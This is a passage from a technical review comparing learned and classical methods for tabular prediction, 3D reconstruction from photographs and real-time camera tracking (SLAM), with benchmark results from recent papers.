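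Across 142 datasets, foundation models clearly won on 50%, at least matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets. The researchers tried only 25 settings for each conventional model, so more tuning might have improved those models' results, but the researchers also did not fine-tune the foundation models.

The evidence on very large tables conflicts. In May, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. Purucker and colleagues, several of whom work for Prior Labs, found that the same model fell far behind on the 22 largest datasets in BeyondArena. The choice of datasets may explain the difference. BeyondArena is the better guide to what a new user should expect, because its selection criteria are independent.

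TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on a shortened version of BeyondArena, again in tests by its maker, Prior Labs. Tuned and averaged neural networks, rather than boosted trees, still scored highest on grouped, temporal and large data. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models even on grouped and temporal data. For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the group label, which the standard procedure removes, so the results on grouped data need an independent check.

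If these results hold, boosted trees have also lost first place on large tables, but to networks trained on each table in the usual way. Trees may still be a good choice for some large tables, because these results are averages over few datasets. There is also no dependable shortcut for choosing a model. *Revisiting Metafeatures to Explain Model Differences on Tabular Data* searched the TabArena results for dataset traits that explain the gaps between model families. No trait reliably explained the gap between trees and ordinary networks, and the one robust association for foundation models did not generalise.

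### Speed, memory and distillation

To make a prediction, a boosted tree model compares values with thresholds only a few hundred times, which an ordinary processor can do almost instantly. A foundation model also has to use information from the training table for every prediction, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Storing intermediate results avoids much of this computation but takes up memory.

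Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, give the example of a fraud detector that has to answer in under 2 milliseconds. In their tests, the boosted-tree model CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on one processor core, while the foundation model TabICLv2 took 151 milliseconds on a GPU. They tried to combine the foundation model's accuracy with the trees' speed through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The foundation model estimates a probability for each training row, and XGBoost learns from the true labels and from these estimates, which carry more information than a yes or no.

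When the foundation model makes its estimate for a row, its input must not include that row's label, or the model will mostly repeat it. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the training rows into five parts and labelled each part using only the other four. CatBoost's ordering of rows guards against a similar leak.

On 153 classification datasets, the distilled XGBoost took 1.9 milliseconds. The average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.908 for TabICLv2, 0.882 for the distilled trees and 0.876 for ordinary CatBoost. Distillation therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between CatBoost and TabICLv2. The distilled trees beat CatBoost on only 51% of datasets, although their wins were about twice as large as their losses. CatBoost used the same settings on every dataset, although the abstract describes it as tuned. Most of the gain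 came on tables with 21 columns or fewer. On one table with 1,558 columns, where TabICLv2 trailed CatBoost, the distilled trees did worse than both.

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the main processing layers in eight foundation models with a single linear step. Across 171 classification datasets, the median loss of AUC was at most 0.002 for every model. With one of its 24 layers left, TabPFN-3 answered queries 2.4 times faster and used about a sixth of the memory, though the regression version lost much more accuracy than the classification version. This suggests that, at least in classification, pretraining helped these networks overtake boosted trees more than depth did.

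A model can need too much memory to be usable. Loza and colleagues had to reduce the number of training rows for LimiX, another foundation model, on a table with 17 columns and fewer than 12,000 rows, even with a 47-gigabyte GPU. All nine foundation models they tested lost accuracy when the test population differed from the training population. They didn't test trees, so their study doesn't show whether trees would have held up better.

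Hospitals often have limited hardware too, which favours trees on local servers. The evidence that trees are more accurate on clinical data is weaker. Cannistraci and Vogt's collection of 171 datasets included eight clinical ones, among them the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and eICU. On average across the collection, TabFM beat tuned boosted trees even with half its layers removed. Trees may still be more accurate on some clinical tables, but the average cannot show which ones.

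### Licences, regulation and use in industry

Companies can use XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost for free. Anyone can download the TabPFN-3.5 weights, but the free licence allows only research and evaluation. It forbids companies from using even the model's outputs in internal commercial decisions, so a bank must buy a licence from Prior Labs to score real applicants. TabICLv2 is an open alternative, but it scores about 300 Elo points lower on TabArena.

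Regulation is another reason for caution in lending. Baesens and colleagues cite European data protection and AI law and the Basel rules on bank capital, which require lenders to show that their risk models are explainable and do not discriminate. Methods for explaining individual predictions exist for both foundation models and trees. But adopting a foundation model would change how a bank builds and checks its models, because the bank would no longer fit a separate model to each portfolio. Boosted trees do not fully satisfy the preference for familiar methods either, since regulators and much of the industry still use simpler, older linear and logistic models as their reference.

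Leaderboards do not show which models companies use in production, and independent figures are hard to find. In May 2026, Prior Labs counted more than three million downloads of TabPFN and over 200 published applications. However, the downloads include those by students and automated installations, and a published application may never be used outside the laboratory. TabPFN is also sold through Amazon, Microsoft and SAP, which makes it easier to adopt but does not show how widely it is used. In credit scoring, Baesens and colleagues still describe boosted trees, often combined with a separate explanation method, as the standard choice when a lender wants a highly accurate model.

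## Reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs

Structure from motion, the classical method for building a 3D model from photographs, consists mostly of geometry that people worked out by hand, so it is a more direct test of the value of human knowledge than boosted trees are. It takes overlapping photographs of a static scene and computes the position and direction of each camera and the locations of the scene's visible points. Surveyors use it to map land from drones, and other programs use its camera positions to render a scene from new viewpoints.

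Neural networks can now do the whole reconstruction in one pass. By late 2026 they were much faster than the classical method and worked better on difficult photographs. Classical geometry still produced the most precise results, often starting from a network's estimate.

### From photographs to cameras and points

The first step is to find points that a program can recognise in more than one photograph. SIFT, the hand-designed procedure used in early ImageNet entries, finds distinctive spots, such as the corner of a window, and describes each one with 128 numbers. These numbers stay similar when the camera moves closer or tilts. The program then pairs each description in one photograph with the most similar one in another. Many of the pairs are wrong because one window often looks like another.

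The program can detect most of the wrong pairs using geometry. A spot in the first photograph corresponds to a real point at an unknown distance along a ray from the first camera. In the second photograph, that ray appears as a line, called the epipolar line, and the matching spot must lie on it. The line's position depends on the cameras' relative position and orientation, which the program has not yet computed.

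RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, finds the relative position even when some pairs are wrong. It picks a few pairs at random (five are enough if the focal lengths are known), calculates the camera positions they imply, and counts how many of the other pairs fall close to their epipolar lines. After many tries, it keeps the answer that fits the most pairs and discards the pairs that don't fit. If half the pairs are wrong, five random ones are all correct only about once in 32 tries, but 145 tries give a 99% chance of drawing at least one sample with no wrong pairs.

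The next step, triangulation, places a 3D point where the rays from two cameras meet or nearly meet. Two photographs cannot determine the scale, because a doll's house seen from nearby looks like a real house seen from further away. At least three photographs therefore have to overlap for distances in different parts of the model to agree. COLMAP, the most widely used free program, adds photographs to the model one at a time. The newer GLOMAP estimates all the camera rotations together, and then all the camera positions and 3D points.

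### Bundle adjustment

Each of these steps leaves small errors. Bundle adjustment reduces them by changing all the cameras and points together until the points project as closely as possible to where SIFT found them:

minimise Σᵢₖ ρ(‖πᵢ(RᵢXₖ + tᵢ) − xᵢₖ‖)

Xₖ is the position of point k. Rᵢ and tᵢ rotate and shift it into the coordinates of camera i, πᵢ projects it onto that camera's image, and xᵢₖ is the spot that SIFT found. The reprojection error is the distance in pixels between the projected point and xᵢₖ. The function ρ squares small errors but grows more slowly for large ones, so a few surviving wrong matches cannot dominate the sum.

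Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a point lies 5 metres in front of it and 0.5 metres to the side of its axis. The point projects to 1,000 × 0.5 / 5 = 100 pixels from the centre of the image. SIFT found it at 102, so the reprojection error is 2 pixels. The program could remove this error by moving the point 1 centimetre sideways, by moving it about 10 centimetres closer, or by turning the camera about 0.11 degrees. But moving the point changes where it appears in every other photograph, and turning the camera shifts every other point in this one. Bundle adjustment looks for the combination of changes that most reduces the total error, recalculates the errors, and repeats.

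With this lens, turning the camera by one degree moves points near the centre by about 17 pixels. A program that can locate features to within a pixel or two can easily detect an error of that size, which is why the method can be so precise. But the method only improves on a starting guess, and a bad guess can lead to a bad answer. Blank walls, sparse photographs, cameras that rotated without changing position, and buildings with identical sides can all spoil the guess or leave too few matches to correct it.

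### Networks that predict the scene directly

Feed-forward models skip these steps. DUSt3R (2024) takes two photographs and predicts a point map for each, which gives every pixel a 3D position in the first camera's coordinates. A program can then calculate the camera parameters from the point maps. For more than two photographs, users had to combine the pairwise results by optimisation.

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement with a large transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network takes up to hundreds of photographs and predicts their cameras, depths and point maps together. It has almost no built-in geometry. Its layers alternate between comparing patches within each photograph and comparing patches across all of them. It processes ten photographs in about 0.2 seconds. VGGT makes its predictions relative to the first photograph, while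 its successor π³ treats all the photographs alike, so their order does not matter.

Training adjusts these networks' weights to reduce their error on many scenes with known cameras and depths, and nobody programs in epipolar lines. The networks learn, among other things, which scenes are likely, and this can make up for missing evidence. VGGT, for example, recovered a plausible scene from two photographs that did not overlap, where the classical method would have nothing to match.

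Wang and colleagues found that bundle adjustment, a classical refinement method, still improved VGGT's results. On RealEstate10K, a set of house-tour videos, it raised VGGT's camera-pose score from 85.3 to 93.5 out of 100, even though the scoring method allowed partial credit for errors of up to 30 degrees.

### Where each approach wins

*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison. It tests classical pipelines, networks and a new hybrid system, GLUEMAP, on five datasets. Each pair of photographs is assigned the larger of two angular errors, one in the cameras' relative rotation and one in the direction from one camera to the other. The score, AUC, is the share of pairs with an error below a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to a chosen limit. A high score with a limit of 1 degree requires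 precision, while the score with a limit of 30 degrees mainly shows whether the reconstruction worked at all.

ETH3D contains sharp photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, with camera positions known to the millimetre:

| Method on ETH3D | AUC at 1° | AUC at 3° | AUC at 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT with GLOMAP | 45.6 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| VGGT | 8.6 | 24.0 | 35.0 |
| π³ | 13.2 | 36.1 | 48.9 |
| π³ with bundle adjustment | 30.6 | 55.1 | 65.1 |
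| GLUEMAP before bundle adjustment | 20.3 | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| GLUEMAP | 53.0 | 76.9 | 83.6 |

At the 1-degree limit, the classical pipeline scored more than three times as high as π³. Bundle adjustment more than doubled the scores of both π³ and GLUEMAP at that limit, so most of the precision came from geometry. But GLUEMAP also beat the classical pipeline, which suggests that a network provides a better starting estimate than the classical steps do.

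The ranking reversed on CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from all sides, often with little texture and little overlap between photographs. At a limit of 30 degrees, SIFT with GLOMAP averaged 56.4 and π³ averaged 89.5. The classical pipeline often failed to reconstruct the object at all. With 40 photographs per object, however, SIFT scored 50.0 at the strict limit of 3 degrees, compared with 47.1 for π³.

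The classical baseline relied partly on deep learning. Pan and colleagues used a trained network to remove pairs of photographs that showed different but similar-looking places, and gave GLOMAP only the remaining pairs. Without this filtering, GLOMAP might have done worse on scenes with similar-looking parts.

### Why extra photographs help optimisation but not networks

IMC2021 consists of tourists' photographs of landmarks, taken with different cameras in different light. Pan and colleagues ran each method on small samples and on the full collections. These are the AUC scores at 3 degrees:

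| Method on IMC2021 | 5 photographs | 10 | 25 | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT with GLOMAP | 39.6 | 50.1 | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| π³ | 46.2 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 35.2 |
| GLUEMAP | 54.3 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 73.0 |

π³ was ahead of the classical pipeline with five photographs and far behind it with the full collection. Part of that gap may come from the reference cameras used for scoring. Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* that the reference cameras for this dataset were themselves computed with structure from motion. That could inflate the classical pipeline's score, but it doesn't explain why the score of π³ fell as photographs were added.

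Each extra sighting of a point adds a term to the sum that bundle adjustment minimizes, and independent measurement errors partly cancel. Ideally, 25 sightings would give a fifth of the error of one. Extra photographs can also link pictures that share no matches. For example, a photograph taken in the late afternoon may match both one taken at noon and one taken at dusk.

A feed-forward network has no such sum to reduce. *BA-T* (2026), a paper on a network with repeated refinement steps, notes that a network that predicts only once has no systematic way to correct its errors afterwards. More photographs also make the task harder. If a network compares every photograph with every other, doubling the number of photographs gives it four times as many pairs to compare, and most of the new pairs may show unrelated parts of the scene.

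Pan and colleagues tested this on sequences from LaMAR, a dataset of large buildings and their surroundings. They counted the steps between overlapping photographs needed to get from the most central photograph to the farthest. As that number grew, the accuracy of VGGT, π³ and a similar network called MapAnything consistently fell. Taking more photographs of the same stretch did not help, and VGGT and MapAnything did better with fewer. The results are consistent with irrelevant comparisons making the networks less accurate, but they don't rule out other explanations. For example, the networks may do worse on large collections because they usually train on small sets of photographs.

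GLUEMAP is designed to address this problem. It runs π³ separately on each photograph and its closest neighbours, at most 25 at a time, and merges the small reconstructions with classical averaging. It then applies bundle adjustment to SIFT matches, to matches found by a network, and to "virtual" points taken from the network's depth maps, which constrain the cameras where real matches are scarce. On the full LaMAR scenes, with 6,587 to 9,319 photographs each, π³ ran out of memory on a processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. GLUEMAP scored 80.6 at 30 degrees, and the SIFT pipeline scored 28.3.

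Deep learning could therefore displace the handcrafted method even on large scenes. The handcrafted method could process all three, but on two of them it mostly failed to put the parts together correctly.

### VGGT-Ω and the effect of scale

The classical lead in precision may be temporary if networks merely need more data and computation. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to VGGT at sizes of up to 10 billion parameters. As they increased the training data in tenfold steps from about 2,000 scenes to 2 million, the average error in the predicted 3D points fell at every step, from 0.275 to 0.073, or roughly 36% per tenfold increase. Larger models also did better, and the gains from data and model size had not clearly levelled off.

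This is the pattern that "The Bitter Lesson" predicts. The paper's own tests used only ten photographs per scene, however, a setting that suits networks. Meza and colleagues provide an independent check on all 25 high-resolution ETH3D scenes. They counted the share of cameras that each method placed within a given angle and distance of the truth:

| Method on ETH3D | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Seconds per scene |
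|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2.1 |
| π³ | 22.4% | 62.4% | 2.7 |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 87.5 |

The share of precisely placed cameras rose fivefold from VGGT in 2025 to VGGT-Ω in 2026. VGGT-Ω slightly outperformed COLMAP at the looser limit in about a fortieth of the time, but COLMAP still led by 22 percentage points at the strict limit. Another year of similar progress would erase that lead, but the last few centimetres of accuracy may be harder to gain.

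Stronger claims for networks depend partly on how the baseline scored. *AMB3R* (Wang and Agapito, 2025) reports that its network, without bundle adjustment, estimated relative rotation to within 5 degrees for 98.2% of image pairs on ETH3D, compared with 49.0% for COLMAP. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (Chui, Andrade-Loarca and Cremers, 2026) reports 96.7% for COLMAP on the same dataset with the same kind of score. The two papers may have used different scenes or settings, but when COLMAP can score either 49% or 97%, a single win over it proves little. The same was true of early wins over XGBoost on tabular data.

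### Aerial surveying

Surveying depends on precision, which should favour the classical method. *A Comparison of Multi-View Stereo Methods for Photogrammetric 3D Reconstruction* (Li, Vosselman and Nex, 2026) tested COLMAP and nine learned methods on drone photographs of an island and an urban area. With 100 photographs of the island, COLMAP took 22 minutes and VGGT one minute.

The researchers give only one accuracy figure for COLMAP, from a test on 20 urban photographs. Its typical error was about 2.4 metres, worse than those of the networks VGGT (1.6 metres) and DUSt3R (1.2 metres). But the researchers had shrunk every photograph from 6,000 pixels across to 512, the most the networks could accept, so each pixel covered 28 centimetres of ground instead of 2.4. The test compares the methods on small images, which is of limited interest to a surveyor who can run COLMAP on the full-size photographs.

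With 50 or 100 photographs, several of the networks, including VGGT, produced models in which one surface appeared as two or more separate sheets. Li and colleagues concluded that such faults still limit the use of networks in high-precision mapping. They describe Pix4Dmapper and Agisoft Metashape, commercial programs built on the classical steps, as mainstream tools in the field, and they used Pix4Dmapper to make their reference model of the urban area.

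### Which steps networks have taken over

Neural networks have largely replaced older image search methods for choosing which photographs to compare, and clearly improved on them. They also produce better first estimates of the cameras when there are few photographs or few matches.

Handcrafted and learned methods still compete at finding and matching points. Chui and colleagues gave COLMAP matches from eLoFTR, a trained network, instead of SIFT. On ten-photograph samples from RealEstate10K, COLMAP's score at 30 degrees rose from 46.5 to 80.9, close to VGGT's 85.3, so much of the apparent failure of classical geometry there came from poor matching. But on ETH3D the same change lowered the share of accurate rotations from 96.7% to 76.6%. Pan and colleagues also found mixed results on the landmark photographs, where another learned matcher did better than SIFT with five photographs but worse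 on the full collections. They still call SIFT the standard choice, although it disappeared from image classification more than a decade ago.

Bundle adjustment has best resisted replacement by deep learning. Chui and colleagues tried to replace it with DeepBA, a small network that repeatedly predicts changes to the cameras and depths from the current reprojection errors. For 292 photographs, DeepBA took 56 seconds after matching, compared with 988 for COLMAP. But on ETH3D, with identical matches, it got 33.8% of rotations right to within 3 degrees, while COLMAP got 76.5%. At 10 degrees the gap was much smaller, 69.1% to 76.9%. Running ordinary bundle adjustment after DeepBA improved its results on CO3D.

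Running a network and then bundle adjustment now looks like the best general choice. Meza and colleagues refined VGGT-Ω's cameras with bundle adjustment and used them to render new views of nine scenes. The refined cameras gave the best images in eight scenes, and the whole process took less than half the time COLMAP needed at its usual settings. Without refinement, VGGT-Ω's cameras gave far worse images than COLMAP's in every scene.

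Some developers still prefer the classical pipeline on its own. *GASE* (2026) describes a system that turns photographs into simulated environments for training robots. Its developers tried VGGT, π³ and another network for the initial reconstruction, found them faster but less precise than COLMAP, and chose COLMAP.

### Classical reconstructions as training data

The networks also depend on the method they are replacing. They train on scenes with known camera parameters and depths, and Pan and colleagues note that these training sets typically combine computer-generated scenes with 3D models built by classical techniques.

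For VGGT-Ω, Wang and colleagues started with about 40 million videos and used a vision-language model to discard the 90% that looked unsuitable or unlikely to give accurate results. They matched frames from the remaining videos with SIFT and several learned matchers. VGGT supplied the initial camera estimates when RANSAC found too few consistent matches, and COLMAP then refined them by bundle adjustment. A classical stereo method computed the depths. People judged 1,000 of the resulting reconstructions, and the team trained XGBoost, CatBoost and a random forest on these judgements to reject poor ones. These classifiers used handcrafted features such as the angle between viewing rays. About 800,000 videos remained, and other datasets brought the total to about 4 million scenes.

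Knowledge of geometry helped the team that did most to make the classical pipeline unnecessary. One of its members, Johannes Schönberger, also co-wrote COLMAP, GLOMAP and GLUEMAP. That knowledge is probably less useful to someone who only wants a model of a room, since a free neural network can now produce one in seconds.

The dependence on classical labels may also weaken. Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω partly on 18 million unlabelled videos, by training one copy of the network to match another copy's predictions for the same frames after random changes to their colours, rotation and order. Using this method for a tenth of the training steps lowered the error slightly, from 0.073 to 0.070. However, both copies started from a network already trained on labelled scenes.

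## Tracking a moving camera in real time

Structure from motion works on a finished set of photographs, without a deadline. A drone, a robot or a pair of augmented-reality glasses has to estimate its position as it moves, while building a map of its surroundings. This task is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It uses the same geometry as structure from motion, but has to process each picture within a limited time. Neural networks now match points and recognise places better than handcrafted methods in many difficult conditions, but geometric optimisation still computes the final positions in most of the strongest systems.

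### What SLAM adds to reconstruction

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. The program has no time to compare a new picture with all the earlier ones, and it cannot wait for later pictures that might resolve an ambiguity. Some systems refine the whole path after the recording ends, which is useful for mapping but not for steering.

Most devices also carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second. It works in the dark and supplies the scale that a single camera cannot determine. But the program has to add up accelerations twice to get a position, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The program normally uses the camera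 images to correct these errors, and it relies on the IMU when the images show only blur or a blank wall.

Each new position still builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate into drift. The main remedy is loop closure, in which the program recognises a place it has seen before and corrects the map so that the two visits agree. Tracking without this step is called odometry.

### The front end and the back end

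According to Cioffi and Scaramuzza's *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026), visual SLAM systems have had two parts for nearly three decades. The front end decides which points in different pictures show the same physical point. The back end computes the camera path and the map that best fit those matches.

Researchers widely regard ORB-SLAM3 as the most robust handcrafted system, according to Cioffi and Scaramuzza. It finds corners in each picture and describes them with ORB, a faster alternative to SIFT. To find a known point in the next picture, it assumes the camera keeps moving at its current velocity, predicts where the point should appear, and compares descriptions only near that spot. Many other systems use Lucas-Kanade tracking, a method from 1981 that shifts a small patch of one picture until its brightness pattern matches the next picture.

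ORB-SLAM3 runs in real time by dividing the back end's work. For every picture, it adjusts only the current camera position. It keeps some pictures as keyframes and runs bundle adjustment on the part of the map around them, while a separate process looks for loops.

Engineers usually write the back end's problem as a factor graph. Each unknown, such as a camera position, is a node, and each measurement is a factor connecting the nodes it depends on. The program then chooses the unknowns by least squares:

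minimise Σₖ ‖eₖ‖² / σₖ²

Here eₖ is the difference between measurement k and the current estimate, and σₖ is the expected error in that measurement. In bundle adjustment, the factors are sightings of points. IMU readings and recognised places add more terms to the sum.

### How a loop closure spreads the error

Suppose a robot drives 10 metres down a corridor, then another 10, and returns in two legs of the same length. It measures the legs as 10.5, 10.1, −9.9 and −9.9 metres. These add up to 0.8, so the program places the robot 80 centimetres from where it started. The program then recognises the starting point in the camera image and adds a factor requiring the first and last positions to be the same.

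The program now has to change the four legs by −0.8 metres in total. Changing a single leg would add 0.8² = 0.64 to the sum of squares, but changing each leg by 0.2 adds only 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, so least squares spreads the correction evenly. If the pictures from the first leg were blurred and the expected error there is twice as large, squared changes to that leg count a quarter as much, so it takes four sevenths of the correction.

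| Position in metres | After leg 1 | After leg 2 | After leg 3 | After leg 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Before loop closure | 10.5 | 20.6 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Equal expected errors | 10.3 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Larger expected error on leg 1 | 10.04 | 20.03 | 10.01 | 0 |

The last row is nearly right because the expected errors were similar to the real ones. A good value for σ can therefore matter as much as a good measurement. A false loop closure damages the map in the same way, because the program bends it to join two places that only look alike.

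### From predicting positions to predicting matches

The first learned systems replaced both the front end and the back end. The survey *Deep Learning for Visual Localization and Mapping* (2023) describes this approach as training a network to map images directly to camera pose. DeepVO (2017) and TartanVO (2021) worked this way. They performed fairly well on poor images, but Cioffi and Scaramuzza report that such networks performed poorly with environments and motions unlike those in their training data.

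DROID-SLAM, which Zachary Teed and Jia Deng presented in 2021, uses a network for a narrower task. For each pair of overlapping pictures, the network predicts the optical flow, which is how each pixel moves between them, and a confidence for each prediction. Bundle adjustment uses both to update the camera poses and the depth of every pixel. The new poses and depths imply a new optical flow, which goes back into the network for another round. The bundle adjustment is differentiable, so training can calculate how changes in the predicted flow affect the final poses and adjust the network accordingly.

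DROID-SLAM tracks every pixel of a shrunken image, which takes a lot of time and memory. Its successor DPVO follows a small number of randomly chosen patches instead, and DPV-SLAM adds loop closure to DPVO.

Newer systems start from the feed-forward models used in 3D reconstruction. According to *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026), MASt3R-SLAM was the first to run such a model in real time. Its network processes two pictures at a time. VGGT accepts more, but it runs out of memory at about 60 pictures on a 24 GB GPU. VGGT-SLAM therefore runs VGGT on short batches, each sharing one picture with the next, and joins the resulting small maps.

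The first VGGT-SLAM fitted a transformation with 15 adjustable numbers at each join between maps, because a wrong guess about the lens can stretch or skew a map as well as rotate and rescale it. Adjusting so many numbers let the map warp badly between loop closures, and the fit could fail completely when the camera saw only a flat wall or floor. Version 2.0 uses the picture that both maps share. One camera took it from one place, so the camera's position, direction and lens must be the same in both maps, and only the relative scale has to be estimated from the 3D points. A factor graph then adjusts all the keyframes together.

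For loop closure, another network finds earlier pictures that look similar to the current one, and the system uses a score computed from one of VGGT's internal layers to check whether they overlap with it. The score was 1.03 for an example pair that did overlap and 0.55 for two office cubicles that the other network had wrongly matched. Maggio and Carlone report that the system has about 23% less pose error than the first version on TUM, a standard dataset, and runs in real time on a ground robot's onboard computer. The improvement came from better use of geometry and of what VGGT already computed, since they did not retrain it.

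### Which learned components cause the gains

DROID-SLAM differs from ORB-SLAM3 in its matches, its confidence values and its repeated exchange between network and optimisation. Cioffi and Scaramuzza tried to find out which of these makes learned systems better. They replaced ORB-SLAM3's descriptor matching with DROID-SLAM's flow network and kept ORB-SLAM3's tracking, mapping and loop-closing structure. In a further version, they also used the network's confidence to weight each match in the bundle adjustment that locates the camera, and to reject low-confidence matches when adding points to the map.

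The systems used a single camera and no IMU in these tests. TartanAir consists of simulated scenes, some dark or with fast motion, and the learned systems had trained on other scenes from the same dataset. UZH-FPV contains real flights by a racing drone. The table gives the number of sequences each system tracked, its average position error, and its time per frame on one UZH-FPV sequence.

| System | TartanAir: tracked of 15 | Error | UZH-FPV: tracked of 10 | Error | Time per picture |
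|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 8 | – | 4 | – | 25 ms |
| With learned flow | 15 | 0.48 m | 5 | – | 51 ms |
| With learned flow and confidence | 15 | 0.34 m | 10 | 0.63 m | 51 ms |
| DROID-SLAM | 15 | 0.28 m | 10 | 2.87 m | 360 ms |
| DPVO | 15 | 0.24 m | 10 | 1.38 m | 38 ms |
| DPV-SLAM | 15 | 1.76 m | 10 | 1.08 m | 91 ms |

Learned flow alone was enough for the modified ORB-SLAM3 to finish every TartanAir sequence. The original system often failed there because sharp camera acceleration made its predicted positions wrong, so its search areas missed the true matches. The flow network did not depend on a prediction of the camera's motion. On the drone flights, however, flow without confidence allowed the system to finish only one more sequence. When the camera pointed down at 45 degrees, the floor moved quickly through the image and the network's predictions became unreliable. ORB-SLAM3's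 fixed statistical tests for bad matches were not enough to deal with this, but the network's confidence also dropped, so the optimisation could give those matches less weight.

Cioffi and Scaramuzza conclude that learned matches and confidence explain the gains, and that the repeated exchange with bundle adjustment is unnecessary. Their conclusion is convincing for a finished system but less so for training. The flow network still refined its predictions internally, in up to 20 steps. Its weights also came from DROID-SLAM, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained without the built-in optimisation would produce equally useful confidence values.

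The lead on the drone flights was also not uniform, since DPV-SLAM had a lower position error than the best hybrid on three of the ten sequences. DPV-SLAM's poor result on TartanAir had been mainly due to incorrect loop closures. In two of the drone sequences, the camera lost two frames and every version of ORB-SLAM3 then lost track, so the researchers scored all systems only on the part before the gap.

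Speed is a more serious limitation for a drone. The UZH-FPV camera delivered a picture every 33 milliseconds, and only the original ORB-SLAM3 processed pictures that fast, even though the test computer had an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. The most accurate system in that test, a hybrid, could not have kept up with the drone's camera.

### Where learned front ends help

Smaller networks can run fast enough to track a camera in real time. In *DL-VINS-Factory*, Lim, Chong and Ling (2026) attached several learned front ends to the back end of VINS-Fusion, an established classical system that combines a camera with an IMU. Networks such as RaCo and ALIKED chose the points to track, and either Lucas-Kanade tracking or a network called LightGlue matched them between pictures. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot, every working single-camera combination processed 29 to 47 pictures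 a second on two drone datasets.

These are some of the average position errors in metres, with one camera and no loop closure:

| Points and matching | EuRoC, indoor drone | NTU-VIRAL, campus drone | Botanic Garden, wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted corners, Lucas-Kanade | 0.154 | 1.260 | 1.377 |
| RaCo, Lucas-Kanade | 0.166 | 1.110 | 1.109 |
| RaCo, LightGlue | 0.168 | 0.877 | 1.526 |
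| ALIKED, LightGlue | 0.146 | 0.978 | 2.051 |

On EuRoC, a well-lit indoor dataset, the differences were small. With two cameras, no learned front end beat the handcrafted corners, and the classical system OKVIS2 had less than half their error. LightGlue helped most on NTU-VIRAL, where the camera took only ten pictures a second and the view changed a lot between them. In the garden, where the robot drove nearly straight through dense vegetation, Lucas-Kanade worked better than LightGlue, although it improved when a network chose the points.

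All the front ends failed in smoke at the limit of 160 points per picture. When Lim and colleagues raised the limit to 256, some combinations with Lucas-Kanade recovered, but none with LightGlue did so reliably. Lucas-Kanade could still follow the few patches that remained visible, while LightGlue needed distinctive descriptions. On a recording from a dark cave, two learned front ends drifted by about 16 metres, mainly because of an error near the end rather than the darkness. The device was standing still in front of a seated person who kept moving, and the program interpreted that movement as the device's own. Without the last minute or so, the errors were below 1 metre.

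Learning had a clearer advantage in place recognition. Lim and colleagues compared a method based on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with a handcrafted one that treats an image as a collection of standard small patterns. With the DINOv2 method, the program found valid loops for 23.5% of keyframes on EuRoC, up from 5.7%, and for 44.7% on NTU-VIRAL, up from 22.5%. The program still used geometry to check each proposed loop, accepting it only if enough points in the two images fitted one camera motion.

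### Walking through Zurich with smart glasses

Many SLAM benchmarks use short recordings with careful camera movements. *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale* (Krishnan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one, LaMAria. Participants wore Project Aria glasses, a research device from Meta, on 63 trips through Zurich that covered more than 70 kilometres. Some trips were at night or included a tram ride, when the camera records a stationary interior while the IMU registers motion.

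The researchers placed markers on survey points whose positions were known to within a few centimetres. They then used each system's estimated path to calculate the markers' positions and scored each one by its distance from the true position. An error of up to 5 centimetres scores 100, an error of 1 metre scores 60, and an error of 10 metres or more scores 0.

| System | Sensors used | Short trips | Long trips | Low light | Moving vehicles |
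|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPVO | 1 camera | 9.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 1 camera, IMU | 28.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| OpenVINS with Maplab | 2 cameras, IMU | 26.0 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Aria's SLAM | 2 cameras, 2 IMUs | 90.7 | 70.8 | 84.2 | 53.6 |

DPVO, the only learned system in this table, scored low partly because it does not use an IMU. A set of 13 easier recordings allows a fairer comparison, because ORB-SLAM3 also ran on them with a single camera and no IMU. ORB-SLAM3 failed on seven, including all three recorded with the glasses on someone's head. DPVO finished all 13, but its errors on the head-worn recordings were between 29 and 42 metres, too large for the tracking to be useful.

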